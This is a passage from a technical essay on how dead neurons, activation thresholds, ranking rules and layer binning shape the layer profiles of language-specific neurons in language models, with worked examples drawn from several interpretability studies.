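If some neurons in a layer never fire, the layer's width overstates how many neurons could receive a label. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for such dead neurons in OPT, an older family of models, using versions with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. The test corpus had over 20 million tokens, including encyclopedia articles, code, legal texts and European Parliament proceedings.

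In the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons in some layers never fired. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the layers. Larger models generally had more dead neurons. The 350-million-parameter model had none, and it is also the only one that applies normalisation after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before it.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent a limited number of simple patterns, such as particular words, so a large model has more neurons there than it needs. Many live neurons in these layers did respond to just a few tokens. The researchers acknowledge that some dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their corpus. A neuron that fires only on Tibetan, for example, would look dead in a corpus without Tibetan, so a study of language neurons should identify dead neurons on the same texts it uses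 to select language neurons.

Dead neurons give the enrichment ratio a second possible denominator. Replacing $n_l$ and $N$ with the number of live neurons in the layer and in the model can change the result considerably, as in this invented example:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dead neurons | 7,000 | 0 |
| Selected neurons | 60 | 200 |
| Selected, as a share of all neurons | 0.6% | 2% |
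| Selected, as a share of live neurons | 2% | 2% |

The late layer has more than three times as many selected neurons, but a live neuron is equally likely to be selective in either layer. If the selection method requires some activity, it can never pick a dead neuron, so the count expected by chance should also be based only on live neurons. The share of all neurons still describes how much of a layer's width has a label. This correction ignores differences in how often live neurons fire.

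The OPT results do not carry over directly to newer models. As *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* notes, the activation functions in most modern models do not produce exact zeros, so researchers have to choose a range that counts as inactive. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, call a neuron dead in these models if its value after the activation function stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on every input. They measured the first, middle and last layers of several models:

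| Model | Feed-forward block | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | Plain, ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | Plain, GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | Gated, SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | Gated, SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | Gated, SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The gated models have almost no dead neurons by this rule. In Llama-2-7B, the first layer contains 23% of Tang and colleagues' language assignments, and removing 0.05% of its neurons from the denominator would make no visible difference. The five test datasets were all in English, which could make neurons for other languages look dead, so the low figure is more convincing. The comparison doesn't show that gating is the reason, since the models also differ in other ways.

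The result also depends on what counts as inactive. The SiLU function can output values as low as about −0.28. A neuron whose gate output stayed near −0.25 would count as live for Singh and Sajjad, but it would never fire under Tang and colleagues' LAPE rule, which requires a value above zero. A live count for use with LAPE should therefore apply that rule.

Newer training methods can also produce dead neurons in gated models. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon, an increasingly popular algorithm for updating a model's weights during training, can give some neurons in a layer much smaller updates than others. These neurons learn slowly, which can keep their later updates small, until they contribute almost nothing to the output. *Aurora* defines dead neurons by their persistently weak training signals and small updates, not by an activation threshold.

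Dewulf and colleagues also inspected open-weight models trained with Muon and found dead neurons in all of them, particularly in the early layers. They found none in the small experts of mixture-of-experts models. This fits their explanation that the problem affects weight matrices with more neurons than residual-stream dimensions, since small experts have fewer. A Muon-trained model with a few dense layers at the bottom could therefore have fewer neurons and a larger share of dead ones in those layers. DeepSeek-V3 used a different training algorithm, AdamW.

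### Grouping layers into bins

Many papers summarise a profile by grouping layers. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for neurons associated with helpfulness and harmlessness in models that score a chatbot's answers. They divided the layers of six model architectures into equal early, middle and late groups and found the selected neurons concentrated in the late group. This supports a broad claim about the top of the stack, but the grouping would not reveal a peak confined to one early layer, because the early group contains four layers in the smallest GPT-2 model and twelve in the largest they used.

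LLaMA-2 70B shows how much the choice of bin can matter. The table gives enrichment ratios calculated from Tang and colleagues' assignment counts. The last row is an estimate based on the counts they report for neighbouring layers.

| Bin at the bottom | Share of layers | Share of assignments | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer only | 1.25% | 19.9% | 16 |
| First three layers | 3.75% | 22.3% | 6.0 |
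| First quarter | 25% | 27% | 1.1 |
| First third | 33.3% | about 29% | 0.9 |

The same counts can show a sixfold concentration in the first three layers but slightly less than a proportional share in the first third, because the wider bin combines the narrow peak with the many nearly empty layers above it. The much smaller early peaks that Gurgurov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B would also disappear in a wide bin. But a researcher who picks a narrow bin after seeing the profile can make almost any peak look important, so researchers should set the boundaries beforehand or report every layer.

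Measuring only a few layers is even riskier. A study that sampled the first, middle and last layers of LLaMA-2 70B would find 795 assignments in the first layer and miss the 6,884 in the second. Singh and Sajjad's figures for dead neurons have the same limitation because they omit the layers in between.

Counts from a fixed number of layers are hard to compare across models of different depth. The first three layers are 25% of a 12-layer model, 9% of a 32-layer model and under 4% of an 80-layer model, so they would hold very different shares of the selected neurons even if those neurons were spread evenly. Comparing quarters of each model solves this problem but assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of the layers at any depth. The early peak in LLaMA-2 does not seem to fit this assumption, since it occupies mainly one layer in both the 32-layer and 80-layer models.

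The enrichment ratio also depends on model depth. The peak layer has 23% of the assignments in LLaMA-2 7B and 20% in the 70B model, but the ratios are 7 and 16. The larger model's ratio is higher mainly because each of its layers is a smaller part of the model.

A cumulative curve avoids the need to choose bins. Starting from the bottom layer, count the neurons in order and plot the share of selected neurons found so far against the share of all neurons counted. An even spread gives a straight diagonal line. The slope within each layer is that layer's enrichment ratio. Because the horizontal axis measures neurons instead of layers, the curve also accounts for layer width. DeepSeek-V3's three dense layers, for example, would take up only the first 0.18% of the axis.

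## How activation thresholds and ranking rules change the profile

A layer profile also depends on how researchers select the neurons. They decide what value counts as active, how often a neuron must be active to qualify, how many neurons to keep, and whether to rank each neuron against the whole model or only against its own layer. Different choices can produce different profiles from the same model and texts.

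### The cut-off for "active"

LAPE's cut-off is a gate output of zero, which is a natural boundary in a ReLU model. Most gated models use SiLU, which gives almost the same output for inputs just below and just above zero, so in those models the cut-off is a convention.

An invented neuron shows what the convention can hide. Its gate outputs are normally distributed in every language, with a mean of 3 on French text, a mean of 1 on text in each of six other languages, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in all seven.

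| Cut-off | French tokens above it | Tokens above it in each other language | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.7% | 1.95 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 1.91 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.59 |

With a cut-off of 0, the neuron seems to respond to all seven languages alike. If we raise the cut-off to 2, it counts as more specific to French than most of the examples so far, although its behaviour has not changed.

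A threshold of zero also selects a larger share of gate outputs in some layers than in others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports the average share of tokens on which each layer's neurons have a positive gate output. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share falls from 38% in the first layer to 16% in layer 17 (counting from 0), then rises to 48% in the last layer. In SmolLM3-3B, it falls from 46% in the first layer to 18% in layer 8, then rises to 45% in the last.

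These averages pool all seven languages, so they show that neurons can be more active at both ends of a model without being specific to any language. A selection rule that favours more active neurons could turn this pattern into a U-shaped profile. Researchers could make the test equally strict for every neuron by giving each one its own cut-off, such as the value it exceeds on 20% of all tokens.

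### The minimum-activity filter

Because LAPE ignores overall activity, a neuron that fires on a single token in the whole corpus gets a score of 0, the best possible.

Tang and colleagues exclude neurons that don't exceed a minimum activation probability in any language. They set this minimum at the 95th percentile of activation probabilities across all neurons and languages. In LLaMA-2 70B the minimum is 0.515, so a neuron must fire on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language to be included.

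| | Early neuron | Late neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability in French | 6% | 60% |
| Activation probability in each of six other languages | 1% | 10% |
| French share after dividing by the sum | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Share of each other language | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| LAPE | 1.589 | 1.589 |
| Exceeds 0.515 in at least one language | No | Yes |

The shares are identical, so both neurons have the same score:

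$$\text{LAPE}=\tfrac12\ln 2+6\cdot\tfrac1{12}\ln 12=0.347+1.242=1.589$$

If 1.589 is low enough to be included in the list, the profile will show one French neuron in the late layer and none in the early layer.

This filter is much stricter than necessary to remove accidental scores. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language, so the early neuron would fire six million times on French text. A threshold of 0.1% would keep this neuron and remove those that hardly ever fire.

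A threshold of 0.515 limits the label to neurons that respond to most of the text in a language. A neuron that detects one common French word can't pass, even if it never fires on anything else. Voita and colleagues found many neurons that respond to just a few tokens in the early layers of OPT, so the threshold may exclude a type of neuron that is more common in the bottom layers. This may be reasonable if the aim is to find neurons that handle French in general. But the profile then describes only those neurons, and a layer that looks empty may still contain many that respond only to particular French words.

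The filter also appears to come before the ranking, because the final list still contains about 1% of all neurons. If so, a busier neuron with a worse score replaces each quiet neuron the filter removes, which can lower the count in quiet layers and raise it in busy ones.

By definition, 5% of all neuron-language pairs exceed the threshold. With seven languages, the share of neurons that pass the filter can range from 5%, if each passing neuron exceeds the threshold in all seven, to 35%, if each exceeds it in only one. The selected 1% of neurons is therefore between 3% and 20% of those that could have been chosen. A fair calculation of the count expected by chance in each layer would use only the neurons that pass the filter, much as it should leave out dead neurons.

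The same threshold determines how many languages a neuron is assigned to. In LLaMA-2 70B, a selected neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 52% of Spanish tokens counts for both languages. If the threshold were 0.55, the neuron would count only for French and would add one assignment to its layer's total instead of two.

The filter does not explain the large peak in the second layer of LLaMA-2 70B. All 6,884 assignments there passed it, so each of these neurons fires on more than half of the tokens in its assigned language. The filter could have increased the layer's share by removing less active neurons from other layers, but it can't have made the second layer's neurons fire more on one language than another.

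The activation threshold seems unlikely to explain why LAPE selects so few neurons in the bottom layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It selects 43, 2 and 11 neurons in the first three layers and 691 in layer 28, even though neurons in the first three layers fire on 34% to 38% of tokens on average, compared with 31% in layer 28. These averages don't show how many individual neurons in each layer would pass a high threshold, but they give no sign that neurons in the bottom layers fire too rarely to pass. The threshold could still explain why BLOOM-7B has only 10 assignments in its first ten layers, and repeating the count with a lower threshold would test this.

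A gentler rule is possible. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compares its method with one by Zhang and colleagues, who subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability from the entropy:

$$\text{score}_j=\text{LAPE}_j-\lambda\max_k p_j^k$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $\lambda$ is 0.341. The early neuron in the example would score 1.569 and the late one 1.384. The late neuron still ranks higher, but the early one could rank as high if it were more selective for French.

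### How many neurons to keep

The usual choice of 1% has no special justification. Tang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10% and measured how switching off the French neurons changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. This test does not show whether the layer profile keeps its shape as more neurons are selected.

The profile must eventually flatten. If a method kept every neuron, each layer would have an enrichment ratio of exactly 1. There is also an upper limit at every stage before that, because a layer cannot contribute more neurons than it has:

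$$E_l=\frac{k_l/n_l}{K/N}\le\frac{N}{K}$$

When a method selects 10% of all neurons and counts each one once, no layer can have a ratio above 10, even if every neuron in the layer qualifies. The second layer of LLaMA-2 70B exceeds that limit in the 1% selection, with a ratio of 16 based on language assignments. Researchers who compare ratios from two studies therefore need to check that both kept a similar share of the neurons.

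A larger selection can also contain different kinds of neurons. The method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* labels neurons with either one language or a small group of languages. In SmolLM3-3B, raising its percentage setting from 1.5% to 5% increased the number of selected neurons from 3,885 to 12,444 and the number of language groups from 13 to 33, as neurons for groups of three languages entered the list. If these neurons are distributed differently across layers, the pooled profile will change even though the single-language neurons stay in the same layers.

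The same percentage can mean different things in different methods. LAPE selects 1% of all neurons, which is always 4,587 in Llama-3.1-8B. The newer method uses 1% as a cut-off on how much a neuron's responses to different languages overlap, and 3,626 neurons (0.8%) in the same model meet it.

### Ranking over the whole model or within each layer

LAPE ranks neurons from all layers in a single list. This is fair if a given score means the same thing in every layer, but for some scoring methods it does not.

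Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score how consistently each neuron contributes to its layer's output when a model works on tasks such as programming problems. At each token, they take the vector $\Delta r$ that the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream and measure how far the neuron pushes in the same direction:

$$e_j=a_j\,\big(w_{\text{out},j}\cdot\hat d\big),\qquad \hat d=\frac{\Delta r}{\lVert\Delta r\rVert}$$

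Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{\text{out},j}$ is its output column, and $\hat d$ has length 1. The final score is a conservative estimate of the neuron's average contribution over many tokens, so a neuron whose contribution varies more scores lower than a steadier one with the same average. Wang and colleagues score the output channels of attention in a similar way and also call these channels neurons.

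In Qwen3-4B, high scores were more common in deeper layers on both programming and mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues concluded that late layers would dominate a single ranking across all layers, making it hard to separate a neuron's contribution from its depth.

The formula suggests one reason. The contributions of all neurons in a block add up to the length of its output:

$$\sum_j e_j=\lVert\Delta r\rVert$$

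If late layers add longer vectors to the residual stream, their neurons will have higher contributions on average, whatever the task. A global ranking would then produce a top-heavy profile even if the neurons in every layer were equally specialised.

Wang and colleagues want to switch off task-related neurons at every depth and see what the model loses, so they rank neurons separately within each layer and take a fixed number from each, such as the top five or the top 1%. In some experiments, they skip neurons that also score highly on general text and continue down the layer's list until they have filled its quota.

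Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons from each layer does not suit a layer profile, because it sets each layer's count in advance. A 1% quota in LLaMA-2 70B would select about 287 neurons in each of the 80 layers. Layers 2 and 3 would have the same count, although Tang and colleagues' global ranking gives them 6,884 and 26 assignments, respectively.

The following invented model has three layers of 1,000 neurons. Each ranking rule selects 30 neurons with low LAPE scores.

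| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected by ranking the whole model | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Neurons selected by ranking within each layer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| LAPE of the tenth-lowest neuron in the layer | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The second row would look the same for any model. It also puts very different neurons under one label, because the middle layer has to include neurons far less selective than any chosen from the other two. The last row shows the contrast between layers without a global cut-off. A study that ranks within layers could report that row's values to show how selective each layer's top neurons are.

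A global LAPE ranking also treats layers unequally, but for a different reason than Wang and colleagues' score. Their score grows with the size of a neuron's output, while the LAPE score depends only on the ratios between activation probabilities. However, the zero cut-off and the minimum-activity filter both make the LAPE ranking depend on how often a layer's neurons activate.

### Neurons that the zero cut-off misses

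The newer method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids the zero cut-off. For each neuron, it builds a histogram of the gate outputs in each language. It then calculates how much the histograms of every pair of languages overlap:

$$S_j[k,m]=\int\min\big(h_j^k(v),\,h_j^m(v)\big)\,dv$$

where $h_j^k(v)$ is the density of gate output $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 if two languages produce identical distributions and 0 if they produce completely separate ones. The method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a cut-off, which is 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron qualifies, and its label is the smaller group.

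This method finds neurons whose values are positive in every language but much larger in one, like the French neuron with averages of 3 and 1. It also finds neurons whose values are negative in every language but fall in a distinct range in one. LAPE cannot detect either type if the share of positive values is the same in every language.

The methods differ most on English. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE assigns 61 neurons to English and the new method assigns 188. Of these 188, 70% have a negative average gate output on English text. The share is 72% in SmolLM3-3B and 63% in Qwen3-4B. For the other six languages, it is never above 9%.

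These neurons appear to signal English through low activation. The 188 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have an average gate output of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. The paper describes the negative ones as entirely undetectable by measures based on positive activations, but this is too strong for a neuron that is usually positive in the other six languages, because its activation probability would differ clearly between English and the rest.

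The entropy formula also causes LAPE to miss such neurons. Consider a perfect English detector that never fires on English and fires on 60% of tokens in each of the other six languages. Its LAPE is $\ln 6$, or 1.79, which is close to the maximum of 1.95 and worse than the 1.589 of the two neurons in the filter example. LAPE favors neurons that are active in only a few languages, and silence in a single language lowers the entropy only slightly. If LAPE did select this neuron, it would assign the neuron to the six languages in which it fires. Kojima and colleagues avoid this problem by also selecting the neurons with the lowest average precision.

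Tang and colleagues may therefore have counted few English neurons partly because of their method, not only because English dominates the training text. If English is a model's default and other languages switch neurons on, LAPE could miss many of the neurons that separate English from the rest. Results from the newer models do not establish what happens in LLaMA-2, though even the new method finds fewer neurons for English than for French, Spanish or Indonesian in Llama-3.1-8B.

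### Different neurons with a similar profile

In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons and the new method selects 2,972 single-language neurons. Only 989 neurons are in both sets, which is 22% of the LAPE set and 33% of the new one. This is still far more than the roughly 30 that two random selections of the same sizes would share. In SmolLM3-3B, the result is similar, with 749 neurons shared between sets of 3,962 and 2,254.

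Part of the disagreement comes from how the methods treat related languages. LAPE assigns 715 neurons to Chinese, while the new method assigns only 27 to Chinese alone because it places most of the others in a group with Japanese. But this explains only a limited share of the difference. Even if LAPE had selected all 654 neurons that the new method assigns to groups of languages, the two methods would agree on at most 1,643 of LAPE's 4,587 neurons.

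The two methods agree much more on how neurons are distributed across layers than on which neurons they select. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top quarter of layers contains 67% of the LAPE neurons and 80% of the new method's single-language neurons.

The shared neurons cannot be the only reason for this agreement. Even if all 989 were in the top quarter, removing them from both sets would leave at least 58% of the remaining LAPE neurons and about 70% of the new method's remaining neurons in that quarter, compared with 25% for an even spread. The same calculation for SmolLM3-3B gives at least 55% and about 62%. In both models, two largely separate sets of neurons are therefore concentrated near the output, which is good evidence that this pattern does not depend on the zero cut-off or the entropy formula.

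The evidence is limited because both methods use gate outputs from the same texts. It also concerns only the broad shape of the profile, and individual layers can still change considerably, as the first layer of SmolLM3-3B does.

The paper tested several of the new method's settings on Llama-3.1-8B. Using between 50 and 800 histogram bins instead of 400 made almost no difference to which neurons the method selected. Using 10 bins changed the set more, because wide bins blur the small differences near zero that distinguish many English neurons.

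Replacing the overlap with other measures of how much two distributions differ in shape also gave nearly the same set. The researchers compared sets by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number in either set, so identical sets score 1. The sets from three such measures scored between 0.92 and 0.99. Two measures that also depend on the size of the activations scored only 0.47 and 0.58, and they ranked the neurons with the most variable activations first. If activations vary more in some layers than in others, size-dependent measures will favour those layers.

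### Standardising the response

Researchers can deal with differences in size by expressing a neuron's response relative to how much the neuron normally varies. Wilam does this in his study of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code. For each neuron he measures the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of its activation on ordinary code, and converts an activation $x$ into

$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

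Suppose an early neuron rises by 0.4 when it reads a `for` loop and normally varies by 0.1, while a late neuron rises by 3 and normally varies by 2. The late neuron has the larger raw response, but standardising, which here means dividing each rise by the neuron's normal variation, gives the early neuron a score of 4 and the late one 1.5. If activations generally vary more in late layers, a raw ranking will favour late-layer neurons more than a standardised ranking will.

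The choice of baseline also affects which neurons are selected. Wilam calculated separate means and standard deviations for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the text it appears. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as `for` loops and the function `len`, he then selected the 5% of neurons with the largest standardised responses. When he merged the 20 kinds of position into fewer, the new sets shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the originals, depending on how he merged them. For 78 to 167 of the constructs, merging changed the set more than keeping the 20 kinds and drawing new prompts did.

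Wilam compares different ways of standardising, so it does not measure how much standardised and raw lists would differ. A separate result shows that standardised and raw values can lead to opposite conclusions about the size of a response. During training, the standardised response grew for 144 of the 169 constructs, while the raw response shrank for 148. The two measures diverged because the neurons' normal variation also shrank. Wilam uses standardised values to decide which neurons respond to a construct and raw values to describe how large the response is.

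Standardising can make a trivial response look enormous when a neuron hardly varies, because the response is divided by a very small standard deviation. Wilam sets a minimum standard deviation to prevent this, and changing that minimum had almost no effect on his results. A study of language neurons would need to check again whether the minimum affects the results, especially in layers with many inactive neurons.

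Even with standardised responses, the peak layer can depend on which layers are included. When Wilam excluded the last of the 24 layers, the layer with the largest response changed for 41% of constructs. If he calculated each layer's response separately, the last layer must have been the peak for all of these constructs, because removing a layer cannot move a maximum that lies elsewhere. The change would barely affect the account of the model if the new peak were layer 23, but would alter it completely if the new peak were layer 5. Wilam considers the peak layer too unstable to use and compares constructs across all neurons at once.

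The last layer is unusual in Llama-3.1-8B too. Its neurons have positive gate outputs on 48% of tokens, compared with 35% in the layer before. A study that reports a peak near the output should therefore give the result both with and without the last layer.

### Checks for a layer profile

The simplest check is to repeat the count with different thresholds. For LAPE, this means changing the cut-off for "active", the minimum activation probability and the selected percentage one at a time, and reporting the count for every layer after each change. Lowering the minimum activation probability to 1% would be particularly informative for BLOOM-7B. If many language-specific neurons then appeared in its bottom layers, the original result would show only that those layers lack language-specific neurons active enough to pass the original filter. If the layers stayed empty, the claim that they lack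 language-specific neurons would be much stronger.

A study should report results under both ranking rules. The global ranking gives the number of selected neurons in each layer, and the within-layer ranking gives the score that a fixed share of each layer reaches. When the two disagree, the likely causes are differences in scale between layers or a few extreme neurons, and the distribution of scores in each layer can show which cause applies.

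The last check is to repeat the selection on resampled text. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the bootstrap to create 100 new datasets by drawing from the original one with replacement. They label the neuron again on each dataset and count how often each label appears. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A neuron is stable if this takes one label or a few rather than many.

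Yan and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with two existing labelling methods. One method's labels were noticeably more stable than the other's. These results are not evidence about language neurons, but the procedure works with any selection method. Applied to LAPE, it would show how often each neuron is selected and how much the count in each layer varies. Both are useful because a profile can stay stable even when the selected neurons change.

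Researchers should resample whole articles instead of single tokens, because tokens from the same article are not independent. Wilam's two sets of prompts had a similar problem. They used different names and surrounding code but shared the same eight basic structures for each construct, so the difference between the two sets understated the uncertainty. He resampled the structures to get more realistic estimates.

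Resampling one corpus cannot show what would happen with a different kind of text. When Wilam kept his prompts but changed the weight given to features such as scope and length, the responses typically shifted more than twice as much as between his two sets of prompts. A language-neuron study should therefore repeat the count on a second corpus. This has already been done for Llama-3.1-8B, where Wikipedia and web text gave similar LAPE profiles.

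## Do the same profiles appear where the function is absent?

If a layer contains many specialised neurons because it performs a learned function, that concentration should be weaker in a network that has not learned the function and in a task that does not need it. Researchers have made such comparisons using untrained networks, grammar instead of facts, reworded questions, and text in a different script or word order.

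### Untrained networks

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed the neurons of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers, from random initial weights to the end of training. They looked for "expert" neurons for 200 concepts, such as earthquake, joy and house. For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences containing a word with that meaning and 1,000 sentences for other concepts, then used a translation model to translate them into the other languages. For each sentence, they recorded each feed-forward neuron's highest activation on any token. They scored the neurons by average precision, as Kojima and colleagues did for languages, and kept the top 500 for each concept in each language.

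In the model with random weights, the first layer has more experts than any other. After 1,000 training steps, experts are even more concentrated there. By step 100,000, the profile is very different. The first layers still have many experts, but the count then falls to its lowest point at layer 10, rises to two later peaks, and is low again in the last layer. The profile changes little after that. The larger BLOOM-7B1 shows the same trends.

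Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the peak in the untrained model to word overlap, the only cue available before training. Even with random weights, each token has its own vector. A word such as "earthquake" therefore enters the first layer as nearly the same vector in every sentence, and a given neuron responds to it in nearly the same way.

As a rough model, suppose an untrained first layer has 4,000 neurons, and each neuron's inputs for different tokens are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. By chance, about 0.13% of the neurons, or five, will receive a value above 3 for "earthquake". For each of those five, a sentence with 25 other tokens has about a 3% chance of containing another token that exceeds 3. The neuron therefore separates sentences with the word from about 97% of the rest. Separating sentences by chance is harder in later layers, because attention mixes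 in the surrounding words and the vector for "earthquake" varies more from sentence to sentence.

A peak in the first layer alone therefore doesn't show that the layer has learned a function. The later peaks are better candidates for learned functions, since they appear only with training. The test still can't distinguish a response to a word from a response to its meaning, because few of the 1,000 comparison sentences for a concept are likely to contain the word.

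The result concerns concepts, so it does not show what LAPE would find in an untrained model. LAPE would still select its usual 1% of the neurons, so the number selected would not reveal that the model was untrained. Suppose a random neuron fires on about half of all tokens, and this share varies across seven languages with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points because their common words differ. The 1% of neurons with the lowest scores would then have a LAPE of about 1.93, so close to the maximum of 1.946 that the scores would reveal that the model was untrained.

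It is also hard to predict which layers those neurons would be in. Attention mixes each token with others from the same text, so in higher layers every position in a French text could carry a trace of common French words. That could make random neurons in higher layers as selective for a language as those in the first layer. Token identity alone also doesn't easily explain why the peak in LLaMA-2 70B is in the second layer rather than the first. Running LAPE on the same architecture with random weights would show how much of the profile depends on training.

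Wilam ran his method on random weights, though for Python constructs and not languages. The method subtracts a neuron's response to the same word in a comment or string, so word identity should matter less. For each construct, he drew two sets of prompts and selected the 5% of neurons with the largest standardised responses to each. In the untrained version of OpenCoder-1.5B, the two selections shared 28% of their neurons on average, compared with the 5% expected by chance. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4.19 billion training tokens, they shared 84%. Resampling the basic structures that both sets of prompts share lowered these averages to 21% and 74%.

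Training therefore accounts for most of the agreement, but even in the untrained network the overlap is roughly four to six times the chance level. The architecture and the prompts are enough to make some neurons repeatedly look specialised. They also provide enough information for a linear classifier, using the neurons of one untrained layer, to distinguish genuine constructs from the same words in other roles with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

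These results show that the trained model's lists are not merely an artefact of the prompts and the architecture. They don't show whether the layer profile changes, because Wilam compared specific neurons across the whole model. The neurons on a repeatable list are also not necessarily important to the model. The lists were already repeatable at the first checkpoint, where removing the selected neurons raised the model's loss by a median of 0.06 more than removing random ones. By the end of pretraining, the median difference was 0.40.

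### What changes during training

Riemenschneider and Frank also trained a separate linear classifier at each layer of BLOOM-560M to identify the input language from the residual stream, using one randomly chosen token per sentence. At training step 1,000, accuracy was high throughout and rose slightly towards the output. At step 400,000, it was 57% in the first layer. It increased up to layer 5, fell until layer 14, then recovered to its earlier level near the output.

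At step 1,000 the model could not yet write meaningful text in any language. When Riemenschneider and Frank let it generate freely with the expert neurons held at typical values, it produced mostly punctuation. Yet its top layers already contained clear information about the input language, so detecting language in the top layers of a trained model does not show that those layers convert a shared representation into French or Chinese. The classifier results also don't show whether the number of language-specific neurons in the top layers changes between the two stages, which the argument from profiles depends on.

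The concept neurons also become more alike across languages. In the trained model, any two languages share about one sixth of their 500 experts for a concept. The overlap is greatest in layers 10 to 17. The early layers contain many experts, but few are shared between languages, so an early neuron that picks out the Spanish word for earthquake is usually not an expert for the Chinese word.

That helps interpret the nearly empty bottom layers that Tang and colleagues found in BLOOM-7B. The early experts appear to detect word forms, which makes many of them selective for one language in practice. LAPE's minimum-activity filter excludes neurons that respond only to particular words, so the bottom of BLOOM may contain many language-selective neurons that were not counted.

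The same selection rule can also pick neurons with different effects at different stages of training. At step 10,000, holding the Spanish experts for a concept at their typical values made the model write mainly Spanish text. At step 400,000, the same procedure, still based only on Spanish sentences, produced mostly English text about the concept. Because the researchers changed neurons in many layers at once, the result shows that the effect of the selected set changed, but not whether the effect of any single layer did.

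### Facts and grammar

Dai and colleagues found that most of BERT's knowledge neurons, which they linked to individual facts, are in its topmost layers. This fits an older view that lower layers handle grammar and higher layers handle meaning. Niu, Liu and colleagues (*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, 2024) applied the same attribution method and selection thresholds to English grammar to test whether this location is specific to facts.

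One test by Niu and colleagues uses sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". Their search method always selected one neuron in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers for prompts with "these" or "those", and never for prompts with "this" or "that". When they set this neuron to zero, plural words such as "two" and "several" became less likely, even though the search had not used them. The word "scattered" also became less likely, although it is grammatical with a singular noun and only more common with plural ones. They infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

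The grammar neurons in BERT are concentrated in the same top layers as the fact neurons. Niu and colleagues argue that location therefore cannot distinguish factual from grammatical information, and suggest that one mechanism may handle both. If choosing between "those" and "that" gives the same profile as recalling a capital city, the profile is not evidence that the top layers specialise in facts. But the shared location does not show that there is only one mechanism, because two mechanisms can occupy the same layers.

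A defender of knowledge neurons can reply that facts and grammar use different neurons in the same layers. Dai and colleagues selected about four neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capital cities, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09. The neurons were also more active on sentences that expressed their fact (0.485 on average) than on sentences that mentioned only its subject (0.019). Neither of the two neurons that Niu and colleagues identify for singular and plural is among the nine that Dai and colleagues list for three example facts. Three facts are too few to settle whether the neurons differ, but the comparison could easily cover every fact and grammar rule.

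The difference in activity could come from the missing word rather than the fact. In the sentences that expressed a fact, the blank replaced the answer, such as "Dublin", while in the others it replaced a random word. A neuron that only promotes "Dublin" would show the same difference. Some examples count against this explanation. The neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital, and only 1.27 on one praising Dublin as a destination, with "Dublin" missing from both. But these examples come from the extremes of a ranking, so they don't amount to a controlled test.

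The reply can support the claim that certain neurons respond to certain facts, but it doesn't justify inferring the function of the top layers from the profile, since those layers also contain the grammar neurons.

The selection method may favour the top layers of BERT. Dai and colleagues measure neurons only at the blank. In the bottom layers, the vector at that position contains little more than a marker for the missing word, and attention brings in the rest of the sentence over several layers. Neurons that depend on other words in the sentence, such as "Ireland" or the noun "horses", can therefore appear at the blank only after some of this mixing. Almost any fill-in-the-blank task could thus give a profile with few neurons at the bottom.

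Results for other models make it harder to assign grammar to particular layers. Niu and colleagues publish short lists of neurons for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, which they chose partly by hand after testing the effects of suppressing them. The table shows the number of neurons for determiner-noun agreement, with singular and plural combined.

| Model | Type of noun | Neurons listed | In the first layer | In the last two layers |
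|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | Regular | 30 | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | Irregular | 18 | 4 | 7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (32 layers) | Regular | 17 | 0 | 14 |
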